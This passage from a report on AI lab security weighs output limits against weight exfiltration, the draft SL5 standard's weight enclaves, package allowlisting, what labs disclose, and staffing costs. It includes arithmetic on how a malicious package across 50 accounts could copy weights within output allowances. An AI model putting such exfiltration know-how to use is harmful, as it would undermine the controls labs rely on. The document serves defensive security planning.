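RAND's other example is much weaker against a malicious package. Each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy 1 TB. A malicious package installed by all 50 researchers could use every allowance at once and copy it in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two months. That rate is also far above the limit of 1% of the weights per year that RAND suggests in the same passage. A laboratory should set a single limit on the combined output of all accounts.

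Some of the experts thought output limits were extremely useful and did little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels.

### Later standards and government guidance

The closest published design to the three levels is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network that run only tested and signed code. Outside the enclaves, people and AI models can run code that hasn't passed a full human review, but only in confined machines with limited privileges.

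The draft has no equivalent of the open level. The whole network is cut off from the internet, so `pip install` from PyPI would fail even in the less restricted part. Outside material enters through a staging area, where automated tools screen it and people review what the tools flag. This screening covers code, but the draft's supply chain requirements are mostly about hardware and data, so a laboratory would have to work out its own rules for packages.

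The draft also gives some support to the view that research and strict separation are hard to combine. It places interpretability research inside the enclaves because that work often needs direct access to the weights, but it bans interactive coding there. A researcher who normally changes a few lines in a notebook and runs them again would have to get each change tested and signed. This first draft concentrates on measures with long lead times and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

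Thiergart and colleagues build on a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. One control blocks all software except what is on an approved list. NIST notes that an organisation can limit approval to particular versions and verify programs with checksums or signatures before they run. This is essentially an allowlist with hash pinning, and it isn't specific to AI.

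The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, has issued more general guidance on AI and cyber risk. According to Chainguard's *Responding to the Five Eyes guidance on AI and cyber risk*, the alliance urges organisations to remove unnecessary software and dependencies and to install security fixes faster. Copying two functions from saucer instead of installing nine packages is a small example of the first recommendation.

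Government rules can also be written for working conditions that few laboratories have. Help Net Security's *Government guide for supply chain security* includes the objection that rules for isolated networks don't suit ordinary developers, who won't give up chat, email and web browsing on their work machines. Running experiments on separate remote machines avoids part of this conflict, because researchers can keep those programs on their laptops.

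### What laboratories disclose

When OpenAI described the package controls it was rolling out in May 2026, it didn't say what the minimum release age was, whether research clusters follow the same rules as staff devices, or what limits apply to outbound traffic.

Anthropic's automated package approvals, as Socket describes them, follow the same steps regardless of what the requesting machine can reach. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold its model weights.

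Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* presents SLSA and an internal system called Binary Authorization for Borg as parts of the company's approach. Borg runs programs on Google's clusters, and the authorisation system checks that a program has gone through the required review and build process before Borg runs it. This resembles the rule for the sensitive level.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues say that naming these contributors doesn't imply their endorsement, so it isn't evidence that any of these companies follows the draft.

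### What the separation costs

Separating exploratory work from sensitive systems could reduce the time spent on package review. Suppose researchers try 60 new libraries a week, each with eight unfamiliar dependencies, and that 12 of the libraries go on to the shared cluster and one to the sensitive level. At 15 minutes per package, reviewing the 12 libraries and their dependencies takes 27 hours. Reading and building the nine packages for the sensitive level might take eight hours each, or 72 hours. The total of 99 hours would require about 2.5 full-time reviewers, compared with 3.4 if all 60 libraries went through a single queue at 15 minutes per package.

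If the sensitive request ends as saucer's did, with a few copied functions and perhaps four hours of work, the total falls to 31 hours, less than one full-time job. The laboratory also needs people to run the open machines, the checking service and the build service. If two engineers do that, the arrangement takes three to five people.

The open machines are probably the largest other expense. Forty GPUs at an assumed $3 an hour cost about $1.05 million a year if the laboratory keeps them running all year, and half of that is wasted if they are idle half the time. Renting machines only when someone needs them is cheaper, but researchers may have to wait for one. Storing three copies of a 6 GB environment costs only about 45 cents a month at the price used earlier for nightly builds.

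Delays are harder to estimate. Suppose a promotion takes two working days to the shared level and ten to the sensitive level, and that researchers lose only a quarter of this time because they can do other work while they wait. They then lose 8.5 working days a week to the 13 promotions, or about 0.3% of the time of 500 researchers. The loss is uneven, since one person may wait two weeks at the most important point in a project.

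RAND's staffing figures are much higher because they cover all of a company's security. SL3 calls for at least 24 people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 for about 100. At a company of 2,000 people, the SL3 figure is also 100. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't lead companies to pay for the highest level of protection, even though they have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

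The open level also needs regular checks. A daily automated scan can look for credentials, internal datasets and private code on each machine, and delete any machine that contains them. Deleting a machine may lose the researcher an afternoon's work, so the scan should give a warning first unless it finds a working credential.
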